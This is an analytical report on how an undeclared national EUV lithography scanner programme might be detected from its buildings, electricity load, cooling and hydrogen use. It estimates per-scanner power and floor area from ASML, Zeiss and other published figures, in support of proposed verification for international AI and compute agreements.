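# What Buildings and Electricity Use Reveal About Secret Lithography Tool Development

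## What would an undeclared lithography programme have to build?

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that puts the circuit pattern onto the silicon, using a machine called a scanner. The scanner shines light onto a mask that carries the pattern, and its optics project a shrunken image onto a wafer, a thin silicon disc with a light-sensitive coating. A moving stage shifts the wafer so that the image repeats across the whole disc. Other machines then etch or add material following the pattern, and the wafer returns to the scanner for its next layer. A chip of the 7-nanometre generation goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026).

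Lithography scanners limit how fine a chip's features can be, and very few companies can make good ones, so they are an obvious thing to count for anyone who wants to cap advanced chip production. But a country could secretly build its own scanner. It would still need buildings, electricity, cooling and a floor that does not shake, and outsiders might notice some of these.

### Deep and extreme ultraviolet

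Scanner generations differ mainly in the wavelength of their light, because shorter waves can print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light at 248 or 193 nanometres and focus it with glass lenses. The best, immersion scanners, add a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the business, says 193-nanometre light made 38-nanometre features possible. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light at 13.5 nanometres. According to *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (2026), a standard EUV machine prints lines with a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of 13 nanometres.

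EUV's shorter wavelength changes almost everything inside the machine. Most materials absorb EUV light, including glass and air, so the beam has to travel through a near-vacuum and bounce off mirrors. ASML describes these mirrors as stacks of over 100 layers, smooth to within less than an atom's thickness. Each mirror absorbs a good part of the light, so the source has to produce far more than the wafer receives. In today's plasma source, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one vaporises it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. ASML's machines repeat this 50,000 times a second. The lasers, vacuum pumps and chillers needed for this process give outsiders more to look for than a DUV scanner would.

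Chipmakers can make advanced chips without EUV. With a technique called multi-patterning, they expose the same layer two, three or four times on a DUV scanner to get finer features than a single exposure would allow. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without any EUV machines. The American Enterprise Institute puts the cost of SMIC's 5-nanometre process at 40 to 50 per cent above that of its Taiwanese rival TSMC, with as few as 20 per cent of the chips working. So a limit on EUV scanners would mostly limit cheap advanced production. Advanced chips could still be made at higher cost with DUV, especially now that China has begun producing its own immersion DUV scanners, as Li reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026).

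ASML makes every EUV scanner in commercial use. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, and it also bought the light-source maker Cymer. EUV became viable for mass production only in 2018, once plasma sources could reliably deliver more than 125 watts of light. A finished machine has over 100,000 parts and costs $150 million to $400 million. Its mirrors come from Carl Zeiss in Germany, which needs months to make and align them. A newcomer has to reproduce this supply chain or find another technical approach. At least one start-up, Substrate in San Francisco, has raised more than $100 million on the claim that it can build a rival machine, according to AIChief.

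### The registry and its gap

EUV scanners are very expensive, few in number and made by one supplier, ASML, so a registry of them would be short, and several authors have proposed one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) puts the scanners in the top tier of hardware to track, with chain-of-custody records and penalties for undeclared transfers or mismatched inventories. A registry could help cap chip output because, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out, the number of lithography machines in a factory limits the number of chips it can make. According to IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, a current EUV scanner exposes more than 170 wafers an hour, which comes to about 1.5 million exposures a year if it never stops. If a chip design has a dozen critical layers that need the scanner, one machine can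 serve roughly 125,000 wafers a year, so limiting the number of machines also limits the number of wafers. But the registry's entries would come from ASML's deliveries, so it would miss any scanner a country built at home and could undercount the total even if every record were accurate.

In June 2026, US officials were worried that one of ASML's most advanced tools had reached China. ASML answered that it had never shipped an EUV machine there, nor any part specially designed for one, as Shah, Dey and Peverieri reported in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*. According to AI Directory, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has said that the company tracks every EUV machine it ships, and that each one is either in monitored use or dismantled and back with ASML. This tracking is already close to a private registry, but even if it is fully accurate, it would not include the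 EUV prototype that Chinese engineers have assembled in Shenzhen.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers how a treaty body might detect unreported chip-making machines. For machines hidden inside a declared fab (a chip factory), Baker suggests inspections, checks for secret rooms and monitoring of the fab's purchases. For a secret fab, Baker suggests satellites and other intelligence, suppliers' sales records, and "challenge" inspections of suspicious places. Checks on purchases and sales are weaker against a home-built scanner because there is no sale of a complete machine to find. Orders for lasers, pumps or mirror blanks might still stand out, but verification would depend much more on physical evidence.

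No agreement in force requires anyone to declare a lithography tool, so "undeclared" here means undeclared under a regime that people have proposed but nobody has adopted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says the political will for it does not exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also treats such agreements as something states may seek in future. A country that secretly develops an EUV scanner today therefore breaks no declaration rule, although it may break export-control or trade-secret law if it uses smuggled parts or stolen designs.

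### Signature, load and base rate

A signature is something a facility does or needs that an outsider can observe, such as a row of chillers on the roof or a gas tank in the yard. Electricity use is a signature too, if someone can measure it.

The load of a machine or site is the electric power it draws at a given time, in kilowatts or megawatts. Megawatt-hours measure the energy it uses over a period. A laser test rig that draws 1 megawatt for eight hours a day, 20 days a month, uses 160 megawatt-hours. An ordinary building that draws a steady 0.22 megawatts day and night uses about the same amount over a 30-day month. Their monthly bills would show nearly the same energy use, and only a meter that records the load hour by hour would tell them apart.

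The base rate is the share of sites with the same signature that are the facility being sought. It matters a great deal here because such facilities are so rare. Suppose a country has 2,000 buildings with big chillers, gas tanks and heavy floors, and two of them house scanner work. A test that catches 90 per cent of the real sites and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others would flag about 102 buildings, and on average fewer than two of them would be real.

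*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found that in a search for hidden data centres, the number of candidate buildings grows as the facility shrinks. It estimates that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts. That threshold does not carry over directly to a scanner hall, which is a different kind of building, but a single EUV scanner draws on the order of one megawatt.

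### From laboratory bench to working fab

A programme begins in component laboratories, where separate teams work on mirrors, lasers, droplet generators, stages and sensors. Most of this work fits into rooms in existing buildings. Polishing a mirror to within an atom's thickness and measuring the result require a steady temperature and a floor isolated from traffic vibration, and coating it requires vacuum chambers. A good optics institute already has all of this, and its power and cooling needs are too small to stand out from those of the surrounding campus. Finding such a laboratory is also weak evidence of a lithography programme, since any country with serious physics departments has many of them.

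The first part of the programme to need a lot of electricity would be the source test stand, which runs the EUV light source without the rest of the scanner. The main laser in a commercial plasma source puts out about 20 kilowatts of light on average and draws several times that from the grid. Nearly all of that power ends up as heat, which chillers have to remove. The light path needs vacuum pumps and also a supply of gas, which keeps temperatures stable, as Bits&Chips explains. An outsider might therefore look for chillers, a strong grid connection and gas deliveries. A weak source would need much less of each, so these signs would grow as the source became more powerful. The Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex has shown a prototype source with an output of 15 watts, as Li reported in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026), compared with more than 250 watts in commercial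 scanners. A source that weak could probably run in an ordinary laboratory building.

The programme has to assemble all the modules of its first complete machine in one room. ASML's EUV scanners are about the size of a school bus and weigh around 180 tonnes, according to DutchNews.nl (2026), and the Chinese prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, as Jacobs reports in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. Such a machine needs a strong floor slab, a crane and a large door, on top of the pumps, gas and cooling that the source already required. It also needs stable ground, because the scanner has to align each layer with the one below to within a few nanometres. Builders can choose a site away from railways and roads with heavy traffic, or pour a thick separate foundation, which a satellite could see only while the pit is open. But the programme needs only one such hall at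 this stage, and it may not have to dig a pit if it refits an existing factory.

To seriously undermine a cap on chip production, a programme would need to build scanners in series, because one slow prototype would add little output. Series production requires an assembly hall with several clean bays side by side, each with its own power, cooling water and gas, plus storage for parts and room for lorries. Slower scanners require a larger hall for the same output. If a home-built scanner processes 17 wafers an hour, a tenth of the commercial rate, the country needs ten of them to match one of ASML's, and each occupies a bay while engineers assemble and test it. Most of the hall's electricity load would come from testing finished machines with the light source on, so it would rise and fall with the test schedule. Shipments might reveal little. ASML's scanners travel by air on several planes,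 according to Tom's Hardware, but a domestic maker could send its modules by road at night or build the hall next door to the customer.

That customer is the fab, where the scanner prints chips. A wafer there goes through hundreds of steps on dozens of kinds of machine, and a new plant costs $10 billion to $20 billion, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank. Nobody can hide a building like that from a satellite, because it has a huge floor area and its own substations, cooling plant and gas supply. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that secret fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because it is infeasible to build plants of the necessary size and complexity covertly. The notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It also describe the supply chain as hard to copy in secret.

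That is convincing for secret fabs, but it does not cover a secret scanner in a known fab, and China already has large fabs full of DUV machines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to verify that a fab has shut down. These should work well for that purpose, because the whole site's electricity use collapses. An extra EUV scanner would cause a much smaller change, adding perhaps one megawatt to a site that may draw a hundred. The site would also already have a stiff enough floor and the necessary gas and cooling.

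## How much electricity does an EUV scanner use, and where does it go?

A current EUV scanner uses about 1.3 megawatts while it prints, and only a watt or so of that reaches the wafer as EUV light. Nearly all the rest becomes heat. A country that built its own scanner would have most of the same losses unless it changed the laser or the optics.

### From the wall socket to the wafer

Most of the electricity goes to the light source, and a large part of that powers the drive laser, a carbon dioxide (CO2) laser that turns the tin droplets into plasma. Radio-frequency power excites the laser's gas, turbines circulate it, and a chain of amplifiers raises a weak starting pulse to full strength. Slides from the EUVL Workshop (2018) show the amplifiers on the floor below the scanner, with a transport system that carries the beam up to the tin.

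ASML (2025) says in its annual report that switching this laser off during pauses immediately cuts the scanner's power use by about 400 kilowatts. The laser must therefore use at least 400 kilowatts, and probably more, since its gas turbines can keep spinning through a short pause. If it emits 20 to 30 kilowatts of light, its efficiency is at most 5 to 8 per cent.

The next step, turning laser light into EUV, loses even more. A 250-watt-class plasma source needs roughly 20 kilowatts of laser light to deliver 250 watts of EUV at the scanner's entrance, an efficiency of 1.25 per cent. The plasma shines in all directions and at many wavelengths, but the scanner's mirrors can only pass on a band about 2 per cent wide around 13.5 nanometres, according to *Characterization of 1- and 2-μm-wavelength laser-produced microdroplet-tin plasma for generating extreme-ultraviolet light* (2020). A large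 curved mirror called the collector catches this light and sends it onward. The best EUV coatings reflect about 70 per cent, according to *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography*, so at least 360 watts must strike the collector for 250 watts to leave it. Tin debris also dirties the collector, so it reflects less over time.

The light then reflects off ten more mirrors. Shintake (2024), in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, counts four in the illuminator, which directs the beam onto the mask, and six in the projection optics. If each mirror reflects 65 per cent of the light, only 1.3 per cent (0.65¹⁰) remains after all ten, which reduces 250 watts to about 3.4. With 70 per cent mirrors, about 7 watts would remain. The mask absorbs more of the light, because it is also a mirror and carries a pattern of light-absorbing material.

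The energy used per wafer gives a check on this. Chipmakers measure exposure as a dose, the light energy that falls on each square centimetre. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) rates ASML's NXE:3800E scanner at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. A 300-millimetre wafer covers about 707 square centimetres, so one full exposure delivers about 21 joules. ASML says the machine uses 5.5 kilowatt-hours for that exposure, or nearly 20 million joules, so about one millionth of the energy reaches the wafer as light.

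TechInsights' *Breaking Down the Environment ‘Budgets’ of Chipmaking* (2025) states that "less than 2%" of the initial energy reaches the wafer. That is technically true, but the actual share is less than one ten-thousandth of that figure. The 2% figure only makes sense for the step from laser light to EUV light.

### Reconciling the published figures

ASML publishes measurements for each of its models, and the table gives a selection from its annual report. A wafer pass is one trip of a wafer through the machine for one exposure.

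| Machine | Year measured | Power (MW) | Wafers per hour | Energy per wafer pass (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B (EUV) | 2018 | 1.44 | 112 | 12.8 |
| NXE:3600D (EUV) | 2023 | 1.23 | 160 | 7.7 |
| NXE:3800E (EUV) | 2025 | 1.26 | 230 | 5.5 |
| EXE:5000A (high-NA EUV) | 2025 | 1.37 | 53 | 25.8 |
| NXT:2150 (DUV immersion) | 2024 | 0.17 | 310 | 0.55 |

The EXE machine has a higher numerical aperture (NA), meaning its optics take in a wider cone of light and can print finer lines. ASML tested it at 53 wafers an hour, before it could run at its full rate of 110, so its energy per wafer looks very high. At the full rate, the same power would be about 12.5 kilowatt-hours per wafer.

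ASML calls these figures "equivalent" power, which combines the electricity the machine takes directly with its cooling and gas flows, converted into kilowatt-hours. A meter on the scanner's cable would therefore read less than 1.26 megawatts, and the rest would appear at the chillers and gas equipment elsewhere in the building. A measurement of the whole site would include all of this power, unlike a measurement of a single bay.

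*EUV-FEL Light Source for Future Lithography*, by Nakamura, Kato and colleagues at the Japanese accelerator laboratory KEK, puts the power use of the plasma source alone at about 1.1 megawatts for 250 watts of EUV, an efficiency of about 0.02 per cent. This fits ASML's table reasonably well. The NXE:3400B had a source of this class, and ASML showed one running at 246 watts. The whole machine used 1.44 megawatts, which leaves about 0.3 megawatts for the moving stages, the electronics and everything else, if the paper and ASML count the same equipment as part of the source.

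TechInsights' *EUV Lithography* gives annual energy instead, at up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours per tool, which averages 1.16 megawatts over the 8,760 hours in a year. The often-quoted 1,170 kilowatts for current tools is the same figure, rounded slightly differently. For high-NA tools, Flaherty's *Power is next challenge for EUV lithography* gives up to 1,400 kilowatts, and van Gerven's *Shining brighter* (2025) gives up to 12.2 gigawatt-hours a year, which averages 1.39 megawatts. These annual totals assume that a scanner runs at full power every hour of the year, which none does, so real consumption should be somewhat lower.

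Flaherty's article also gets its units wrong. It reports that EUV systems need more than 6,100 "gigawatts per year", and that EUV tools alone will use 54,000 gigawatts by 2030. A gigawatt is already a rate of energy use, and 54,000 gigawatts is several times the capacity of all the world's power stations. Both figures should be in gigawatt-hours. TechInsights' own page makes clear that the larger figure covers all the electricity used by leading-edge fabs. EUV tools use about 11 per cent of that, or 5,940 gigawatt-hours, which is close to the smaller figure. At 10.2 gigawatt-hours per scanner a year, 6,100 gigawatt-hours would run about 600 scanners, with a combined average load of 0.7 gigawatts.

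### Does more EUV light need more electricity?

Nakamura and colleagues assume that the load grows in proportion to the light, so they multiply 1.1 megawatts by four and get 4.4 megawatts for a 1,000-watt plasma source. This assumption makes the plasma source look bad, and they are proposing an accelerator to replace it.

ASML's machines have not used more electricity as their EUV sources have become more powerful. The source power delivered to customers has doubled since 2018, from 250 to 500 watts, according to an ASML abstract on SemiWiki. Proportional scaling would have raised the whole machine's load from 1.44 to about 2.9 megawatts, but it fell to 1.26 megawatts. Maas and colleagues expected the NXE:3800E to start at 400 watts rather than 500, but even at 400 watts, the electricity used per watt of EUV has dropped from about 5.8 kilowatts to 3.2.

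Some of this came from the source. Maas and colleagues report that faster and more frequent tin droplets raised the conversion of laser light into EUV by 10 per cent, and ASML also developed a more reflective collector. Another reason is that many of the loads hardly depend on the light output. The vacuum pumps and control electronics have to run whether the source produces 250 watts or 500.

ASML plans a 1,000-watt source for around 2030 or later. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*, its lasers will strike 100,000 droplets a second, twice today's rate, with three pulses per droplet instead of two. The added pulse thins out the flattened droplet before the main pulse hits it. The scanner should then process 330 wafers an hour. If this machine also met ASML's 2027 target of 4.7 kilowatt-hours per wafer pass, it would draw about 1.55 megawatts. At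 today's 5.5 kilowatt-hours, it would draw about 1.8 megawatts. KEK's 4.4 megawatts would mean 13.3 kilowatt-hours per wafer, more than the 2018 machine used, so 1.5 to 2 megawatts is a much better guess.

By the same reasoning, a weak source is harder to hide than its light output suggests. Under KEK's rule, a 15-watt source like the one from Langdao Silex would draw only 66 kilowatts. The real figure is probably higher, because the power used by pumps and cooling does not fall in proportion to the light output, and an immature design wastes more.

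### Exposure and idling

A scanner needs EUV light only while it exposes a wafer. Without a sleep mode, the laser also stays on between exposures and while the scanner waits for the next batch, so the electrical load stays fairly flat.

TSMC began working with its equipment suppliers in 2024 to change this, and in September 2025 it started introducing the changes at three fabs. The company says the programme cuts a scanner's "instantaneous" power by 44 per cent and its yearly energy use by 8 per cent. The 44 per cent cannot apply to the load during exposure, because a scanner that used 44 per cent less power whenever it printed would save far more than 8 per cent of its energy over a year. Taiwan News described the 44 per cent as a cut in peak power, which is wrong if "peak" means the load during exposure.

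The two numbers are consistent if the machine's load falls by 44 per cent, to 56 per cent of normal, when it has nothing to print, and if it spends about 18 per cent of its time in that state (8 divided by 44). A 1.26-megawatt scanner would then drop to about 0.7 megawatts when idle and rise again when printing resumed. ASML's figure of 400 kilowatts for the laser alone would be a cut of only 32 per cent, so TSMC is probably turning down other parts of the machine as well.

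An outsider with good electricity data could pick out a repeated jump of half a megawatt more easily than a constant load. But an operator who wanted to hide a scanner could eliminate the jumps by leaving the laser on. That would waste about 0.8 gigawatt-hours a year, or roughly $80,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is trivial next to the price of the machine.

### Cooling water and hydrogen

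Water carries away most of the scanner's heat. Removing one megawatt takes about 24 litres a second if the water warms by 10 degrees Celsius on its way through. In ASML's *A sustainability mindset* (2024), the engineer Ton van der Net recalls that when his team first looked into power use, the supporting equipment needed as much space as the production lines. Much of the electricity went into cooling and handling hydrogen.

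Chillers use electricity too, and how much depends on how cold the water has to be. ASML is asking chipmakers to supply warmer water in their new fabs, which could save about 100 kilowatts per scanner, or 8 per cent. Warmer water lets a site do more of its cooling with cooling towers and less with chillers, although the site still has to remove the same amount of heat. A new site could therefore have fewer chillers than its electricity use suggests.

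The hydrogen flows through the machine at low pressure and protects the mirrors from contamination. TSMC says each machine consumes more than 400 litres a minute, or 576 cubic metres a day, which weighs only about 50 kilograms. Vacuum pumps then draw the gas out, and nitrogen dilutes it to about half its concentration for safety. Normally a burner then destroys the mixture, using extra fuel and air. ASML attributes more than 20 per cent of the scanner's total energy use to handling hydrogen, which is at least 250 kilowatts for a current machine.

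TSMC and a Taiwanese research institute have built a fuel cell that recovers 30 kilowatts from 320 litres of hydrogen a minute, which is small compared with the scanner's power use. Recycling the hydrogen matters more, and ASML has begun to offer a system that should recover 80 per cent of it and save half of the associated power.

Recycling and on-site production make hydrogen a weaker clue. With recycling, a scanner would need about 10 kilograms of fresh hydrogen a day instead of 50. A secret programme could also avoid deliveries entirely by splitting water on site, using a little over 0.1 megawatts to make all 50 kilograms a day. The programme would still need the pumps and some way to dispose of the exhaust.

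### Different lasers and simpler optics

A solid-state laser makes its light in a crystal instead of a gas. *Characterization of 1- and 2-μm-wavelength laser-produced microdroplet-tin plasma for generating extreme-ultraviolet light* describes such lasers as a possible alternative to CO2 lasers because researchers expect them to turn much more of their electricity into light. *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026) also describes them as more compact and reliable. Their higher efficiency and smaller size would help a programme fit into an ordinary building.

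The difficulty is that a laser's wavelength affects how much of its light the tin plasma turns into EUV. CO2 lasers emit at about 10 micrometres and solid-state lasers mostly at 1 or 2. In the simulations in *Characterization of plasmas driven by laser wavelengths in the 1.064-10.6 μm range* (2022), conversion was best near 4 micrometres. *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* reports that near-infrared lasers actually achieve less than 30 per cent of the theoretically predicted conversion.

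Still, a more efficient laser can make up for a plasma that turns less of the laser's light into EUV. Suppose a solid-state laser turned 20 per cent of its electricity into light, but the tin needed twice as much of that light for the same EUV. The source would then need 40 kilowatts of laser light, and the laser would draw 200 kilowatts instead of 400 or more. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States is leading a four-year, $12 million project on a new type of drive laser, and van Gerven reports that it could make the source about ten times more efficient. The scanner as a whole would improve much less, because eliminating the 400 kilowatts that ASML saves by switching off its laser would still leave about 860, minus any savings on cooling. ASML is keeping a CO2 laser for the main pulse of its 1,000-watt source and using shorter wavelengths only for the two weaker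 pulses.

Removing mirrors could make a bigger difference. Shintake proposes a machine with two mirrors in the illuminator and two in the projection optics, which would let 18 per cent of the light through instead of 1.3 per cent. It would need only 20 watts of EUV for 100 wafers an hour, and Shintake estimates that the electricity used to make the light would fall from about 1 megawatt to 80 kilowatts. The true saving would be smaller, because the estimate leaves out the rest of the scanner and assumes that electricity use falls in proportion to EUV power, which ASML's record contradicts. The machine exists only as a design. Its resolution would be 24 nanometres, or 16 with a smaller image field and a curved mask, compared with 13 for a standard EUV scanner.

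But a country that wants a secret scanner may not care about matching ASML. By Shintake's numbers, a 15-watt source would be enough for about 75 wafers an hour in the four-mirror machine, compared with about six in a ten-mirror one. If such a design worked, a search for megawatt loads could miss it.

### Comparison with a DUV scanner

A DUV immersion scanner would be much harder to find from its electricity use. ASML's models draw 0.15 to 0.17 megawatts, so one EUV scanner uses as much power as seven or eight of them. DUV scanners need less power because their laser produces the right wavelength directly, their lenses let most of the light through, and their optics need no vacuum or hydrogen.

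The immersion scanner uses a tenth as much energy per wafer pass as an EUV scanner. Exposing the same layer four times takes 2.2 kilowatt-hours, less than half of what an EUV scanner needs for a single exposure. The extra etching and coating steps between those exposures also use energy, but in other machines that every fab already has.

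## What do scanner assembly halls and source test stands look like from outside?

ASML is the only company that makes EUV scanners in series, so there are very few examples of such a factory. ASML assembles the machines in Veldhoven, in the southern Netherlands, and develops their light sources in San Diego. Zeiss makes the optics in Oberkochen, in southern Germany. A secret programme would need much less, but ASML, its suppliers and visitors have released enough figures to estimate the size of a smaller site.

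### Floor area and electricity per scanner

The Veldhoven complex looks like a large business park. In 2017, visitors from KIVI, the Dutch engineers' association, saw a central high-rise with laboratories and offices next to it and production halls beyond those. The engineering firm Arcadis also lists warehouses and a parking garage, and dates the oldest part of the complex to 1996. The production halls are cleanrooms, where the air is heavily filtered to keep out dust.

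ASML's first dedicated EUV buildings date from 2009 and had 10,000 square metres of cleanrooms and workspaces, according to Hofman (2022) in *Making EUV*. ASML opened another EUV cleanroom in 2015. Its size is a guess based on the 15,000 cubic metres of concrete beneath it, reported in Innovation Origins' *ASML puts 25 kilometres of piles under new cleanroom*. If the concrete averages 1.5 metres thick, it covers another 10,000 square metres. A visitor from EUV Litho, which organises workshops on the technology, reported after a tour that the factory finished almost two scanners a month in 2019, or about 24 a year. So ASML had roughly 400 to 800 square metres of EUV floor for each scanner it built per year.

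For a smaller factory, the floor area per machine in progress is more useful, because a slow builder has more unfinished machines on the floor. ASML takes around 22 weeks to build a scanner, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*. At 24 scanners a year, about ten are in progress at any time (24 × 22/52), with 1,000 to 2,000 square metres each. This area includes room for assembling modules and for the drive laser, which is much larger than the scanner, as EUV Litho's visitor noticed. The 22-week figure is recent, and if ASML took longer in 2019, it had more machines in progress and less space for each.

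ASML is cutting the 22-week production time to 15 or 16 weeks. It also plans to raise its output of standard EUV machines by about 30 per cent, from roughly 65 in 2026 to 85 in 2027. The number of machines in progress would then fall slightly, from about 27 to 25, so an outsider who measured only the halls would miss the increase in output.

Making the optics may take about as much floor space as assembling the scanners. Zeiss is adding around 25,000 square metres at Oberkochen, and staff moved into the first building in 2026, four years after construction began. If all of this space serves ASML's growth in standard EUV machines, with 20 more a year in 2027 and perhaps another 25 in 2028, it comes to between 550 and 1,250 square metres for each additional scanner per year. The true figure is probably lower, because Zeiss also makes the optics for DUV and high-NA machines.

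Electricity is harder to divide among scanners. ASML (2021) announced a contract for 257 gigawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year, an average of 29 megawatts. ASML was making about 40 EUV scanners a year at the time, so dividing all of that electricity among them gives 6.4 gigawatt-hours each. The true figure is certainly lower, since the company also has offices, research laboratories and a large DUV business. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* gives sales of 535 systems of all types. The contracted supply may also differ from the electricity ASML actually used, so 6.4 gigawatt-hours is only a rough upper limit.

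An estimate based on the power use of a single machine is lower. A finished scanner uses about 1.3 megawatts with its light source on. If it runs like this for a third of its 22-week build, it uses 1.6 gigawatt-hours before it leaves the factory. The one-third is an assumption, but ASML does run the machines at the factory, where EUV Litho's visitor saw lasers and scanners in operation.

### Which features are visible

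Public plans for ASML's second campus, in Eindhoven, give a more detailed picture of what an assembly site needs. Construction began in September 2026, and ASML expects to complete the first phase in 2029, according to Evertiq's *ASML breaks ground on new Eindhoven campus* (2026). A preliminary urban plan by ASML and the city (ASML, 2025) provides for about 428,000 square metres of floor space, half of it for production, on a plot of 357,000 square metres.

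The production halls in this plan are mostly closed blocks, connected to a logistics hall with loading docks. A security fence stands at least 15 metres from them. A ground-level corridor, which ASML calls the "aorta", links the halls so that machines and parts can move through clean air without vibration. ASML does not allow any road above it, so the plan moves an existing public road that would have cut through the corridor further south. Few factories would need to move a road for this reason, and the change would show up clearly in satellite images, but a programme with only one hall would not need a corridor.

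The plan lets office buildings rise to 24 metres in the south and 40 metres in the north. A building's height is a poor guide to its contents, because ASML can put offices on top of its cleanrooms, as it did in Veldhoven in 2015. But the newest machines, high-NA scanners, do need more headroom. The visitor from EUV Litho saw taller buildings going up in 2019 because these scanners would not fit into the existing assembly rooms. A programme that copied the standard EUV machine could use a lower hall than high-NA scanners need.

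Cleanrooms need a lot of air-handling equipment, which usually sits on the roof. The Eindhoven plan requires screens around it, but these only block the view from the ground. The fans and ducts would still show in satellite images unless the builders also covered them. But drug factories and battery plants have cleanrooms with similar equipment, so finding it would not narrow the search much.

Large chillers would be a better sign of a megawatt load, but ASML also cools its buildings with groundwater. *Beschikking van Gedeputeerde Staten van Noord Brabant* (2020), a provincial decision, concerns a system that pumps up groundwater for several ASML buildings in Veldhoven and returns it to the soil. The company also warms offices with waste heat from production, carried through a ring of pipes. It expects the Veldhoven ring to save 69 terajoules a year at full capacity, equivalent to a steady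 2.2 megawatts. A site with such systems would have less visible cooling equipment than its electricity use suggests.

Hydrogen is a more specific clue because EUV scanners need it and DUV scanners do not. In April 2025 Gemeente Veldhoven (2025), the local authority, granted ASML a permit to enlarge a hydrogen tank. Without recycling, a running EUV scanner uses about 50 kilograms of hydrogen a day. Two scanners would empty a typical delivery trailer, which holds around 300 kilograms, in three days, so an outsider might notice either a tank in the yard or regular deliveries. Glassworks, metal plants and chip fabs also use hydrogen, so the clue works best at a site with no other obvious reason to have it.

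At ASML's scale, even the grid connection attracts attention. Brainport Eindhoven's *Where the grid ends, the work begins* describes the grid in Veldhoven as so full that businesses can hardly expand. A site that draws only a few megawatts would be easier to connect, since it would need only a medium-voltage cable and a few transformers, which could stand indoors.

Staff traffic is another visible sign of a large site. Planners expect more than 5,000 vehicles in each two-hour rush period at the new campus and the neighbouring business area. An outsider can judge the company's size from this traffic but can't tell what it makes.

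### Which features are hidden

The most unusual parts of these sites are underground or indoors. For the 2015 cleanroom, builders drove 1,500 piles into the ground, totalling about 25 kilometres in length. They then laid 3,000 tonnes of steel and poured 15,000 cubic metres of concrete, which is almost 1,900 lorry loads at about 8 cubic metres each. Someone watching the site at the time would have seen a foundation far too heavy for an office building, but today only the offices are visible from above.

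The same is true of the equipment for measuring mirrors. Zeiss checks high-NA mirrors in a 5-by-10-metre vacuum chamber that weighs more than 150 tonnes. The chamber has over 100,000 parts, so Zeiss can bring it into the building in pieces. Standard EUV mirrors are about half the size of high-NA mirrors and a tenth of the weight, so a programme that made only standard mirrors could use a smaller chamber. It would still need a very stable floor, but this too would be invisible once the building was finished.

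### Five machines a year

Five scanners a year would add significant capacity, about 600,000 wafers a year if they ran as fast as ASML's and each chip design had a dozen EUV layers. A beginner would need much longer than ASML for each machine, so the size of its operation can't be estimated simply by dividing ASML's by 13.

Innovation Origins reported in 2015 that each of ASML's early machines took a few weeks to build but around a year and a half to adjust. At this pace, a newcomer would need seven or eight machines on the floor at once to deliver five a year, compared with about two at ASML's current pace. The table uses 1,000 to 2,000 square metres and 1.3 megawatts per machine, and again assumes that each machine runs a third of the time.

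| Five scanners a year | 22 weeks per machine | 18 months per machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in progress | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| Assembly floor (m²) | 2,000–4,000 | 7,500–15,000 |
| Average load (MW) | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Load if all run at once (MW) | 2.8 | 9.8 |

So an inexperienced maker should be easier to find than an experienced one with the same output. Its machines may also take up more space, since the Shenzhen prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor. But even 15,000 square metres is only the size of two football pitches, and many warehouses are larger.

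A scanner hall of the low estimate's size would fit into an office-like building. ASML's research building in San Jose, California, has about 2,200 square metres of cleanroom and laboratory space, according to Electronics360's *ASML opens new R&D facility in Silicon Valley* (2021). That is about a ninth of its floor area of almost 20,000 square metres. A scanner hall would need a stronger floor and a larger door, but a programme could add these when refitting the building.

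Other sites would make the modules, as they do for ASML. According to ASML's *No two days are alike in this fast-paced precision cleanroom environment*, over 1,300 manufacturing staff in Wilton, Connecticut, build the parts that hold and move the mask, and over 400 in San Diego make tin-refill modules for EUV machines and complete DUV light sources. Hofman says the drive lasers come from the German company TRUMPF. A secret programme could not buy these modules openly, so it would need more domestic sites than Veldhoven's example suggests. Most of them could be ordinary workshops. The optics works would probably be the largest, at roughly 3,000 to 6,000 square metres if Zeiss's expansion is a fair guide.

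A programme may not need a new assembly hall. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, three years before it opened its dedicated EUV buildings. It was already making DUV scanners, which also need clean air and a floor that does not shake. A country that builds its own immersion DUV scanners, as China now does, could start EUV assembly in the same halls, leaving no new building for a satellite to find. But the site would start using hydrogen, and the power needed by a test bay would rise from at most 0.17 megawatts for a DUV machine to about 1.3 megawatts for an EUV one.

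### Full-power test stands

A source test stand can be much smaller than an assembly hall because it has no wafer stage or projection optics. Its floor also doesn't need to be as stable. But it includes the equipment that uses the most electricity. Nakamura and colleagues at KEK estimate that this equipment draws about 1.1 megawatts for a 250-watt source.

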